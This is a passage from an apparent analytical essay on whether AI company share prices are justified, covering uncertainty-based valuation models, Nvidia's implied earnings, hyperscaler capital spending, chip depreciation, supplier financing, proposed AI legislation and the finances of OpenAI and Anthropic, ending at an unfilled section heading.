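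Pástor and Veronesi treated all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange as one. When the index peaked on 10 March 2000, these companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. The model assumed an equity premium of 3%, a one-in-twenty chance each year that competition would arrive, and a return on book value three percentage points higher than that of companies on the older exchanges. If investors were certain of that three-point advantage, the model would give a ratio of 4.87. To give 8.55, it needs investors' uncertainty about the advantage to have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. In this version of the model, uncertainty accounts for 43% of the peak price.

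Pástor and Veronesi judged whether that much uncertainty was plausible by looking at how much prices moved. Investors react more strongly to news when they are more uncertain, so prices move more. The model predicted yearly volatility of 47% with the uncertainty and about 25% without it. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. Their rough account of the crash starts with Nasdaq companies' return on book value, which fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. They calculated that a rational investor would have responded by cutting the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9, which would have lowered the ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the 3.5 it actually fell to.

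Their estimates for single companies show how a price can be right even when the most likely outcome is poor. Amazon was worth 88 times its book value. The beliefs that justify this price imply that its book value would probably be lower in fifteen years than it was in 1999, but that a few very good outcomes raised the average. Yahoo's price implied a chance of about one in 152 that it would be as profitable over the next twelve years as Microsoft had been over the previous twelve.

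The argument's weakest point is the equity premium. If the premium is 5% instead of 3% and the advantage stays at three points, the uncertainty needed to explain the peak implies volatility of 76%, far more than anyone observed. Pástor and Veronesi consider premiums between 1% and 5% plausible and cite a 2001 survey of academics with a median of 3%. But a model that assumes a low premium will not persuade a critic who thinks investors were demanding too little return for risk. The assumed lifespan also matters. If competition arrives after fifteen years on average instead of twenty, the advantage has to be about five points instead of three.

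The volatility test also can't distinguish uncertainty from irrational excitement, since either can make prices volatile. Pástor and Veronesi concede this, and argue only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the prices. Other economists had proposed that sceptics found it hard to sell technology shares short, or that investors valued the shares for how easily they could trade them. Pástor and Veronesi reply that neither account shows an effect large enough to produce those prices, or explains why they were so volatile. But Weber later found that long-duration shares earn unusually poor returns only where short selling is difficult, which makes the short-selling account harder to dismiss.

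A high multiple on an AI share can reflect investors' uncertainty about future profits as much as their confidence. The 2003 paper found that the ratio of market to book value declines as companies age and investors learn how much those companies can earn, and that uncertainty matters most for companies that pay no dividends. Young AI labs fit that description much better than Nvidia does.

### Shares as options on many futures

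Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) make a related case for AI shares in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*. They argue that a share resembles an option because its owner benefits from good outcomes and can lose no more than the price paid. The option becomes more valuable when a radical innovation widens the range of possible futures.

Uncertainty can also raise the value of shares in a company with debt, though by a different mechanism from Pástor and Veronesi's. Take a data-centre builder that owes $100 billion. If its assets are sure to be worth $120 billion, its shares are worth $20 billion. If the assets have an even chance of being worth $40 billion or $200 billion, their average value is still $120 billion, but the shares are worth nothing in the first case and $100 billion in the second, or $50 billion on average. The extra $30 billion comes from the lenders, who have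 an even chance of losing $60 billion. Lenders who understood this would charge more interest, and the shareholders would lose much of the gain.

A company without debt also has an option if it can wait for news and expand only when the news is good. Firm commitments, like OpenAI's for infrastructure, reduce that freedom. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing. If orders collapsed, Nvidia would lose its expected sales and might still have to pay suppliers for chips it couldn't sell. That would be worse than the interruption in the formula, which only stops the cash coming in.

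The number of options that can pay off is also limited. If four labs compete for a market with room for one, and each is priced as if it had a 50% chance of winning, investors as a group are paying for two winners. Each price may still look sensible to someone studying only that lab.

### Damodaran's breakeven revenues

A more practical way to examine a price is to run the valuation backwards, starting from today's price and working out the revenue, growth or profit that would justify it. Investors can then compare this market-implied forecast with their own.

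In late 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia's value passed $5 trillion, Aswath Damodaran asked in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* how much revenue a mature Nvidia would need to be worth that much. Damodaran teaches finance at New York University and has owned the shares since 2018. In his slides for the same analysis, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, he used a required return of 9% and assumed growth of 4% a year for ever. He took the net profit margin of 53% and the return on equity of 64% from Nvidia's recent accounts.

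The calculation takes four steps:

1. Owners who require 9% and expect 4% growth need cash next year equal to 5% of the price, or $250 billion.
2. A company earning 64% on its equity has to reinvest about 6% of its profit to grow at 4%, so the profit must be about $267 billion.
3. At a 53% margin, that takes about $503 billion of revenue next year.
4. With 4% growth, this year's revenue must be $483 billion.

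Damodaran then allowed for the time Nvidia might take to mature. If it needs five years and pays its owners only 2% a year meanwhile, its value has to rise 7% a year for them to earn their 9%. The breakeven revenue rises at the same rate, to $678 billion. At Nvidia's lower value of $4.3 trillion later that November, he estimated that it would need about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, which means growth of 26% a year. He judged this possible and plausible but not probable, because competition would squeeze both growth and margins. The revenue needed depends heavily on the margin. A company with a 5% margin and a 10% return on equity would need revenue of $8 trillion or more to be worth $5 trillion.

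Nvidia has come close to the lower figure much sooner than the five-year path required. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or $463 billion at a yearly rate, with a net margin of 56%. It forecast $130 billion for the current quarter. Adjusted for that quarter's extra week, the yearly rate is $483 billion, which equals Damodaran's breakeven figure for a mature company worth $5 trillion, though Nvidia is now worth much less than that.

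Damodaran also warned of a "big market delusion", in which investors in each company assume it will win a large share of a promising market, and the assumed revenues add up to more than the market can support. In late 2025 he estimated that investors were valuing the ownership of large language models at $1.5 trillion or more, against combined revenues of less than $100 billion. Anthropic alone was worth more than $1.5 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. His warning is a stronger criticism of AI share prices than any single company's breakeven revenue, though it depends on an estimate of how large the market will become.

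### What Nvidia's price implies now

Nvidia's shares are not priced as if buyers were sure of rapid growth. In July, The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* argued that investors were treating every possible setback as if it would happen. Forecasters expected Nvidia's revenue to rise 83% this year, but its shares had gained only 10%, compared with 142% for AMD and 213% for the memory maker Micron. By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 48% below their record and traded at 15 times earnings over the past four quarters. That multiple was the company's lowest since at least 2014 and lower than those of Microsoft and Broadcom, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*.

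On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Fiscal 2028 Earnings Multiple Drops to About 9.2 Times* (2026) compared Nvidia's share price with forecast earnings of $16.24 to $16.61 a share for the financial year ending in January 2028. The average multiple over the previous five years was about 35. At 9.2 times those forecasts, the share price would be about $150 and the company would be worth $3.6 trillion.

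The table works backwards from that price. It assumes a required return of 10%, about five percentage points above the Treasury yield, and forecast earnings of $16.40 a share. It also treats all earnings as cash paid to shareholders, which is generous, since Nvidia returned $28.1 billion of its $65.3 billion profit to them last quarter.

| Assumed path of earnings | What a price of $150 then implies |
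|---|---|
| Grow 4% a year for ever, starting next year | Next year's earnings are $9.00 a share, 17% below the latest quarter's yearly rate of $10.80 |
| Reach $16.40, drop once, then grow 4% a year | The drop is 46% |
| Reach $16.40, then change at a constant rate for ever | They shrink by just under 1% a year |
| Start at $16.40 and grow 4% a year until the cash ends for good | The interruption risk is 4.3% a year |

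An interruption risk of 4.3% a year means a 36% chance that the cash flow ends within ten years. If investors see Nvidia this way, they are hardly ignoring the possibility of failure. The estimated annual risk falls to 2.6% if they require a return of 12%, because a higher discount rate lowers the present value of future cash, so less interruption risk is needed to explain the share price.

The forecast earnings matter more. *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* (Duprey, 2026) warns that a few shaky assumptions could quickly make the low multiple an illusion. If next year's earnings stay at the present rate of $10.80 instead of rising to the forecast $16.40, the implied interruption risk drops from 4.3% to 1.1%. The price looks cautious against analysts' forecasts, but it leaves little room for failure if those forecasts are too high. Nvidia expects its gross margin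 to slip from about 75% to between 71% and 72% this quarter, though its finance chief, Colette Kress, has reaffirmed a forecast of 75% revenue growth next year.

Expecting a peak is only one reason to pay a low multiple. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) attributed the fall in early November to a board investigation into Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. But these troubles can't fully explain the low price, because The Information had already described it as puzzling in July.

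Morningstar's *This onetime AI market darling is now surprisingly undervalued* gave a more hopeful valuation of Nvidia, at $280 a share. It assumed that revenue growth would peak at 80% in the current financial year and stay robust afterwards, and that operating margins would remain between the high 50s and mid-60s per cent in each of the next ten years. An investor who fully believed that forecast should pay $280. An investor who gave it about a 43% chance, and thought the shares would be worth $50 if it failed, would pay $150. Morningstar forecasts a decade of high profits, but the market price reflects considerable doubt about that forecast.

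Nvidia's price still depends on the distant future. Even if earnings drop by 46% after next year and then grow at 4%, 54% of the company's value comes from earnings after year ten. If earnings never grew again after the drop, a drop of more than 9% would make $150 too much to pay. Buyers at that price need profits close to those of the current boom to last for decades, though they don't need another boom. Data centres brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue last quarter, so those profits will last only if customers keep buying computing power at close to the present rate.

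## The belief that purchases of computing power will keep growing

Five American companies make most of the purchases on which Nvidia's profits depend. The table shows their capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 and the estimates for 2027 come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper by a finance professor at Wharton and a co-author at the hedge fund Point72. The 2026 figures are the companies' own guidance as of October, taken from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Oracle's, which is Wachter and Wachter's forecast.

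| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

Spending has grown more than fivefold since 2023. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures up to 2025 cover financial years that end in June and May, which exaggerates their jump in 2026. The totals also include unrelated spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Neither problem comes close to explaining the increase.

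The companies have given no figures for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Analysts have been raising their forecasts. In June the consensus for the hyperscalers was $920 billion, according to 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (2026). Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs thought that too low and forecast $1.1 trillion, reasoning that AI investment could add 2% to 3% of GDP, as railways and cars once did. By September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion and Hammond's team was forecasting $1.2 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

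Even these forecasts show growth slowing. The June consensus was that it would drop from 84% in 2026 to 22% in 2027. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic but still expects growth across nine American and Chinese cloud companies to slow from 106% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The five American companies have also signed contracts for later years, which Bloomberg put at more than $3 trillion in late October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment and energy. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion and Meta more than $800 billion. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone rose from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end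 of September.

These contracts make a sudden stop less likely, but they guarantee less chip revenue than the total suggests. Some of the money is for consumer hardware or for content such as films. A 30-year lease commits the tenant to pay for the building but not to keep refilling it with new chips, and it outlasts about five generations of servers, even if each lasts six years.

### Why chip sales depend on growth

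Companies buy chips to expand their capacity and to replace what wears out. If K is capacity at the start of the year, g its growth rate and d the fraction that wears out, then

Purchases = (g + d) × K

Suppose capacity starts at 100 units and grows 50% in a year while 20% wears out. Purchases are then 70 units, 50 for expansion and 20 for replacement, and the next year starts with 150. What happens to chip sales in that second year depends on how fast capacity grows:

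| Growth of capacity in the second year | Purchases | Change in purchases | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | +50% | 225 |
| 27% | 70 | none | 190 |
| 20% | 60 | −14% | 180 |
| 5% | 38 | −46% | 158 |
| 0% | 30 | −57% | 150 |

Chip sales can fall by a seventh even in a year when computing capacity grows 20%, a very fast rate for most industries. If capacity then keeps growing 20% a year, sales grow at the same rate, but from the lower level.

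In the earlier valuation, a Nvidia share price of $150 allowed for a one-time 46% drop in earnings after they had reached their forecast, followed by 4% growth. If earnings moved in line with sales, buyers at that price would get their required return even if growth in capacity slowed from 50% to about 5%. But earnings would probably fall further than sales because of Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers.

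The example also overstates how many replacement chips companies would buy in the first years after growth stopped. It assumes that a fifth of capacity wears out every year, but after a boom most of the chips are new. If equipment lasted exactly four years, the five companies could keep capacity level in 2026 by replacing only what they bought in 2022, when they spent $155 billion, a fifth of this year's total. Replacement orders would pick up only as the chips from 2025 and 2026 wore out.

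### What the spending plans imply about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the companies' spending plans to infer what they must believe about AI. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. A sensible company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar spent just earns the required return. If it suddenly wants far more equipment and its required return hasn't changed, it must expect the equipment to produce more.

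In their model, the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies stop adding capital when the output from one more unit equals its yearly cost, which is the required return (15%) plus depreciation (25%). Under the formula, the capital they want is proportional to productivity (z), so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much.

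The size of the jump comes from a short calculation. Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as the last normal year. Spending of $155 billion exactly replaces what wears out if the stock of capital is $620 billion, since a quarter of it wears out each year. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies will have spent $2,452 billion in total, on the forecasts available in June. Let J be the factor by which productivity rose. The companies replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock to J times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

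620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J) = 2,452

This gives a J of 2.69, so planned investment pays for itself only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7 times. Using the October guidance for 2026 hardly changes J, and J would still be 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter use for 2026. If capital wears out at 15% a year instead of 25%, J is 2.2.

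They then consider whether more jumps of the same size will follow, giving 2029 and 2030 each a 50% chance of one. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, not as an estimate of its likelihood.

| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
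| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The investment column matters most for chipmakers. In the moderate scenario, AI is a success by ordinary standards, nearly tripling productivity in the sector and making the whole economy 5% larger. Yet yearly investment settles 60% below the 2027 estimate, because the companies have finished expanding and only replace what wears out. In the transformative scenario, it ends up just 9% above that estimate. Investment keeps growing strongly only if two more jumps arrive by 2030, in addition to the one companies are already paying for.

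Companies will spend more for a while just because they hope for a jump. When the chance of a jump is 50%, companies in the model want $2,966 billion of capital. If no jump comes and the chance drops back, they want $1,763 billion. A quarter of the capital wears out each year, so they could buy nothing for nearly two years before it fell to that level. In Wachter and Wachter's main version of the model, companies adjust gradually, so the overshoot and the slump are both milder.

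They derive the chance of a jump after 2030 from share prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May. If investors require about 8% a year after inflation, the constant-growth formula implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. A jump to 2.69 times the old level is a gain of 169%, so a yearly chance of 4% gives average growth of about 7%. But at 4% a year, there is a 44% chance of no jump in twenty years.

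This 4% is a forecast inferred from share prices, so it isn't independent evidence that those prices are right. It is probably also too high, because the calculation attributes all of the market's growth to AI and leaves out share buybacks, through which companies return cash without paying dividends. If dividends and buybacks together were 2.5% of the share price, and two percentage points of growth came from ordinary business, the same arithmetic would give a yearly chance of about 2%.

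The most important assumption is that the five companies, taken together, are not destroying value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method shows what managers believe, not whether they are right. Managers may share a mistaken enthusiasm, as they did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company may be investing as if it will win a market with room for only one winner. To examine that possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The jump needed ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Each company therefore needs a large jump to justify its own spending, but they can't all be the sole survivor. Companies might also invest too little, for example because managers are cautious or want to protect a monopoly, and in that case the true jump would be larger than 2.7.

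Evidence from outside the AI sector that AI raises productivity or profit is weak relative to the spending on computing power. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, from the tasks AI could perform, that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, though his estimate predates today's models. 龙 reports that in earnings calls early this year, 11% of companies quantified AI's productivity gains in a particular use and only 2% quantified its contribution to profit. Amazon, which sells computing power, sees much stronger demand than these figures suggest. It told investors that its cloud revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

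### The earnings bubble

A share can look cheap because the company's profits are unusually high. O'Mahony (2026) notes in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* that earnings at US technology companies have grown so fast that valuations have fallen even as share prices rose. Critics who accept this can still object that the profits won't last.

The blogger passremarkable, who is optimistic about AI, makes perhaps the best case for the objection in *Schrodinger's Bubble*, pointing out that a shortage of computing power lets companies at every stage of the supply chain charge far more than their costs, and that these margins multiply. Suppose each company charges double what it pays. A chip factory with costs of $10 charges a chip designer $20, the designer charges a cloud company $40, and the cloud company charges users $80. If competition cut every margin to 20% of the price, users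 would pay about $19.50, a quarter as much for the same computing. The three companies' combined profit would fall by 86%, from $70 to about $9.50.

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges $100 for a product that costs it $25. At a 50% margin it would charge $50 for the same product, and its gross profit would fall by two-thirds even if it sold just as many chips. A share that looked cheap at 9 times forecast earnings would then have cost at least 27 times actual earnings.

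passremarkable doesn't accept that AI's high price shows that customers are overpaying, because customers compare it with the cost of employing a person, not with the cost of a cheaper data centre. But the post concedes that competition will eventually pass much of the gain to customers, and that the dispute is really about when. passremarkable expects supply to grow by more than 50% in 2027 and then slow towards 30% a year, while demand grows faster still. Anyone who expects significant spare capacity within three years can, on this view, reasonably call the boom a bubble.

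For now the shortage is real. Cloud capacity was sold out in October, with orders running into 2028, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). But high margins also attract competitors. Amazon designs its own AI chips, and Alphabet has agreed to supply several gigawatts of its chips to outside customers, mostly in 2027. (Companies measure data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large power station.)

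Nvidia's low multiple already allows for some fall in profit, so the earnings-bubble objection is a bigger problem for shares with both high profits and high multiples. In June the median AI infrastructure share traded at 26 times earnings, the highest since the release of ChatGPT, although prices have fallen since.

### How long chips last

A company that buys servers chooses how many years to spread the cost over, and a longer period raises its profit in the early years. Before 2022, large technology companies usually assumed three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet have since moved to six and Meta to five and a half. Amazon also moved to six, but in 2025 it returned to five for some equipment because AI was developing so quickly. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the longer periods reduce the four companies' combined depreciation by more than $10 billion a year.

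The effect grows with spending. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion this year, and about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment. If that share holds, it will buy about $130 billion of such equipment in 2026. Depreciating that equipment over six years would cost about $22 billion a year, and over four years about $33 billion. The $11 billion difference, from one year's purchases, is about a tenth of Alphabet's annual profit at its third-quarter rate.

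People who think the demand is real can reply that changing the depreciation period doesn't change cash flow, and that old chips keep earning rent while capacity is sold out. Wachter and Wachter add that their calculation already accounts for companies replacing most hardware within about four years. They are concerned with whether the investment was justified when the companies made it. These are good replies as long as the shortage lasts. Once customers have a choice, they will probably stop renting the oldest and least efficient chips first.

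Long-lasting chips are good for cloud companies but bad for chipmakers. If cloud companies hold their capacity at 150 units, they buy about 38 replacement units a year when chips last four years, and 25 when chips last six. An investor who owns shares in Microsoft and Nvidia can't count on both slow depreciation at Microsoft and quick replacement orders at Nvidia.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

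CoreWeave's capital expenditure was $21.5 billion in 2025, including equipment that suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, let it pay for later. This supplier credit grew 12.5-fold during the year, according to Wachter and Wachter. Oracle also plans to use supplier financing to reduce its upfront payments on projects, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet supports other companies' building by guaranteeing some of their obligations. At the end of March, its guarantees and similar support for data centres and energy projects exceeded $70 billion.

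A chipmaker that sells on credit can record the revenue before it has the cash. Its sales may then include chips that the buyer could not have afforded without the credit. If the buyer fails, the chipmaker loses both the money it is owed and the buyer's future orders.

Those who see real demand can answer that this credit is small. CoreWeave's capital expenditure in 2025 was about 6% of that of the five largest companies, which paid for most of theirs with cash from their own businesses. In some contracts, the customer finances the supplier instead. Oracle says that customers either pay in advance for most of the equipment for its large AI contracts or buy it themselves and bring it to Oracle's data centres.

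Advance payment is strong evidence of demand if the customer earned the money, but much weaker evidence if the customer is a lab that raised it from chipmakers or cloud companies. Labs account for some of the largest orders, which they may be unable to pay for if their finances weaken. Amazon expects OpenAI to use about 2 gigawatts of its chips, starting in 2027, and Anthropic to use up to 5 gigawatts.

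### From cash to debt

Until recently the largest buyers could pay for all their purchases themselves. In the twelve months to September 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $209 billion of free cash flow. Fitzgerald calculates that they had $62 billion in the latest twelve months. In the third quarter only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was 121% of the cash from its operations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares.

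If the four companies raise their spending to about $1 trillion next year, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, the cash from their operations will have to grow by more than $200 billion to cover it. Otherwise they will need to borrow more, sell shares or run down their savings. A company that spends its own cash can keep building through a year of bad news without having to persuade lenders.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company can fund its plan and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be convenient, but that Amazon can't wait that long to take the opportunity. Alphabet's quarterly profit of $26.2 billion suggests that it could borrow much more. Oracle is in a weaker position, because it was the first of the five to have negative free cash flow and doesn't expect that to turn positive again until 2028.

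Borrowing has a limit. Hammond's most extreme forecast for 2027 was $1.4 trillion, based on the cash the hyperscalers generate and how much the market for highly rated corporate debt can lend. If capital expenditure grows faster than cash flow for several years, lenders will decide how many chips these companies can buy.

### What could interrupt purchases

The simplest risk is that AI progress slows. The industry would then be in something like Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, in which models are useful and the economy is larger, but chip sales are much lower than in 2027.

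Cheaper computation could have a similar effect while progress continues. Meta expects the cost efficiency of its Muse model to improve more than tenfold in the next year. If a task needs a tenth of the chips, people have to use AI ten times as much to keep the same number of chips busy. They may well do so. 龙 reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, which suggests that some customers want more than they can afford. But if Uber keeps to the same budget and gets ten times as much for it, its spending won't pay for any more chips. Purchases will grow only if customers spend more in total as prices fall.

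A shortage of electricity, or of finished buildings to put chips in, would mostly delay purchases. Microsoft has lowered its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. At a 10% discount rate, sales that arrive a year late are worth 9% less today, a modest loss compared with losing the sales entirely. A shortage could also keep prices and margins high for companies whose data centres already have power.

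Tighter credit would hurt most where revenue is already in doubt. Equipment that costs $100 and brings in $30 a year for five years returns about 15% a year, so a company could pay another percentage point or two of interest and still profit. If the equipment brought in $25 a year, the return would be about 8%, and a company borrowing at 9% would stop buying. Lenders who doubt the revenue may also refuse to lend at any rate.

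### Whether legal limits on AI would mean fewer chips

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

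Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

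These measures concern models, so they would affect chip sales only indirectly. While computing power is scarce, a lab that has to wait before developing its next model can use its chips to run existing models for customers instead. A single wait would also cost investors little. At a 10% discount rate, revenue that arrives 90 days late is worth about 2% less.

Repeated waits would do more damage because they would slow growth. Suppose labs produce a new generation of models every six months, and capacity grows in step, by 50% a year. If a 90-day wait stretches each generation to nine months, capacity grows only 31% a year. In the example where purchases were 70 units in the first year, they would be 77 in the second instead of 105. Chip sales would still rise by 9%, but investors who had paid share prices that assumed 50% growth would lose money.

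A limit on capabilities could reduce purchases further. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investment stays above its 2027 level only if productivity jumps again, and a law that prevented more capable models might prevent that jump. But labs that could not build stronger models might compete to make the present ones cheaper and more widely used, which also takes chips. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the Act now, those measures could have little effect on chip deliveries before mid-2028, although companies might cut their orders in anticipation.

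## The belief that AI labs will become profitable

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the largest contracts for AI computing power. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by the small market tracker AIStockWire, puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, with some counted at their maximum value. Neither lab could pay such sums from its present revenue, so suppliers are relying on the labs to grow a great deal or keep finding investors.

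### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from documents and people that journalists consulted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
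| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating result as the company adjusts it | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Cash | $130 billion | $147 billion before its share offering, including a credit line |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors | About $2.2 trillion on the stock market |

Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Computing power rented this way costs much more than power bought under multi-year contracts. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating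 profit of $1.4 billion, about 8% of revenue. Its own adjusted margin is 15% because it also leaves out employees' pay in shares, although that pay is a cost to the other shareholders.

The filing also shows a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of it came from notes that investors could exchange for Anthropic shares. As the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase in what it owed the noteholders as a loss, although it paid out nothing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion for the half-year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

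OpenAI is much further from a profit. Its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. But its losses are growing more slowly than its sales. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third.

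That improvement depends on sales continuing to grow, and OpenAI's may have stopped growing in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales extended to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI calculates its figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly and that its advertising business is scaling up.

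OpenAI's revenue can still grow in the fourth quarter even if its annualized revenue stays flat. At a steady $50 billion a year, it would take in $12.5 billion in the quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales rose during the summer. But after that, quarterly revenue would stop growing.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, its $130 billion would last almost three years, but its plans require more. Stan (2026) reports that in July OpenAI told investors to expect $856 billion of spending on computing power and $278 billion of cash burn (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

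Anthropic's commitments are about as large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company has signed purchases and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the commitments run for up to two decades, but that about $70 billion is due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it must keep growing or start spending its reserves.

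### Why OpenAI's revenue shrank by $20 billion on paper

In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI hadn't lost any customers in between. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that sales through cloud companies are counted differently in the two figures.

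Suppose a customer pays Amazon or Microsoft $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps, say, $30. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the $30 as an expense, which is called gross counting. On certain partner sales, OpenAI counts only its $70 share as revenue, which is called net counting. US accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

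The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The $20 billion difference is money that partners keep.

Counting revenue gross or net changes a lab's ratios but not its profit. If the lab in the example has another $50 of costs, it earns $20 either way, which is 20% of gross revenue or 29% of net revenue. Anthropic counts gross, so its revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks, and its margin would be higher if it counted net. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 25 times its net revenue, or 18 times its gross revenue.

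### What investors have paid for the labs

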